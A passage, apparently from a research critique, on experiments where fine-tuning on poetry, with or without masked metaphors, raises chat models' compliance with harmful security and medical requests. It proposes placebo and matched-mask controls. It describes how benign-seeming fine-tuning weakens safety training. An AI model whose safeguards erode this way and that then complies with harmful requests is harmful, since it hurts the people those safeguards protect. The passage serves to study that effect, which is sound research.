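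The missing condition is a placebo, fine-tuning on the same number of tokens of plain prose. This would probably have an effect, because Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless questions and answers substantially increased compliance with harmful requests for both models and both datasets they tried. The increase was much smaller when they trained a Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, so most of it seems to come from the unfamiliar text. Poems are very unlike the answers a chat model writes, so fine-tuning on them might weaken its safety training whether or not they contain metaphors.

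A version of the poems with the metaphors masked goes some way towards filling the gap. Results for DeepSeek-R1-8B were as follows:

| Test questions | No poetry | Poetry with metaphors masked | Intact poetry | Share of the rise that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 7.0% | 12.9% | 16.4% | 63% |
| Medical | 24.4% | 28.5% | 33.8% | 44% |

The other 37% and 56% can't simply be attributed to metaphors, because the figures are consistent with metaphors causing almost any share of the rise, from none to all. If the detector again found only 45% of the metaphors, masking would remove about 45% of the rise even if metaphors caused all of it. Masking random words in the poems might also have removed just as much. The figures are also imprecise. If each test had 300 questions, as the Qwen tests did, neither gap between masked and intact poetry is much larger than its standard error.

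The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that training on poetry first can make later harmful fine-tuning spread further. Qwen's increases of 29 and 37 points are large enough that chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain them.

### The condition that would settle it

The most useful addition to the masking experiment would be a set of matched literal masks. For every metaphor the detector masked, the researcher would mask a literal word or phrase elsewhere in the same answer, matching it exactly in token count and part of speech, and roughly in position and in loss under the original model. A rate near 47% on security questions would show that metaphors matter beyond their information content, while a rate near 29% would show that hiding any equally informative words has the same effect.

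The researcher would also need to test every model on medical questions. If the matched literal masks left more harmful medical behaviour than the metaphor masks did, the metaphors may still have contained more of the harmful content, and the masks would need to be matched for harmful content too. For the poetry experiment, the equivalent additions are the plain prose and a set of poems with random masks.

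Training an unmasked model for the same number of epochs takes one run and should come first. After that, five runs with the metaphor masks and five with the matched literal masks would detect a 10-point difference about 90% of the time, if the standard deviation between runs is close to the 4.4 points in the Greek study.
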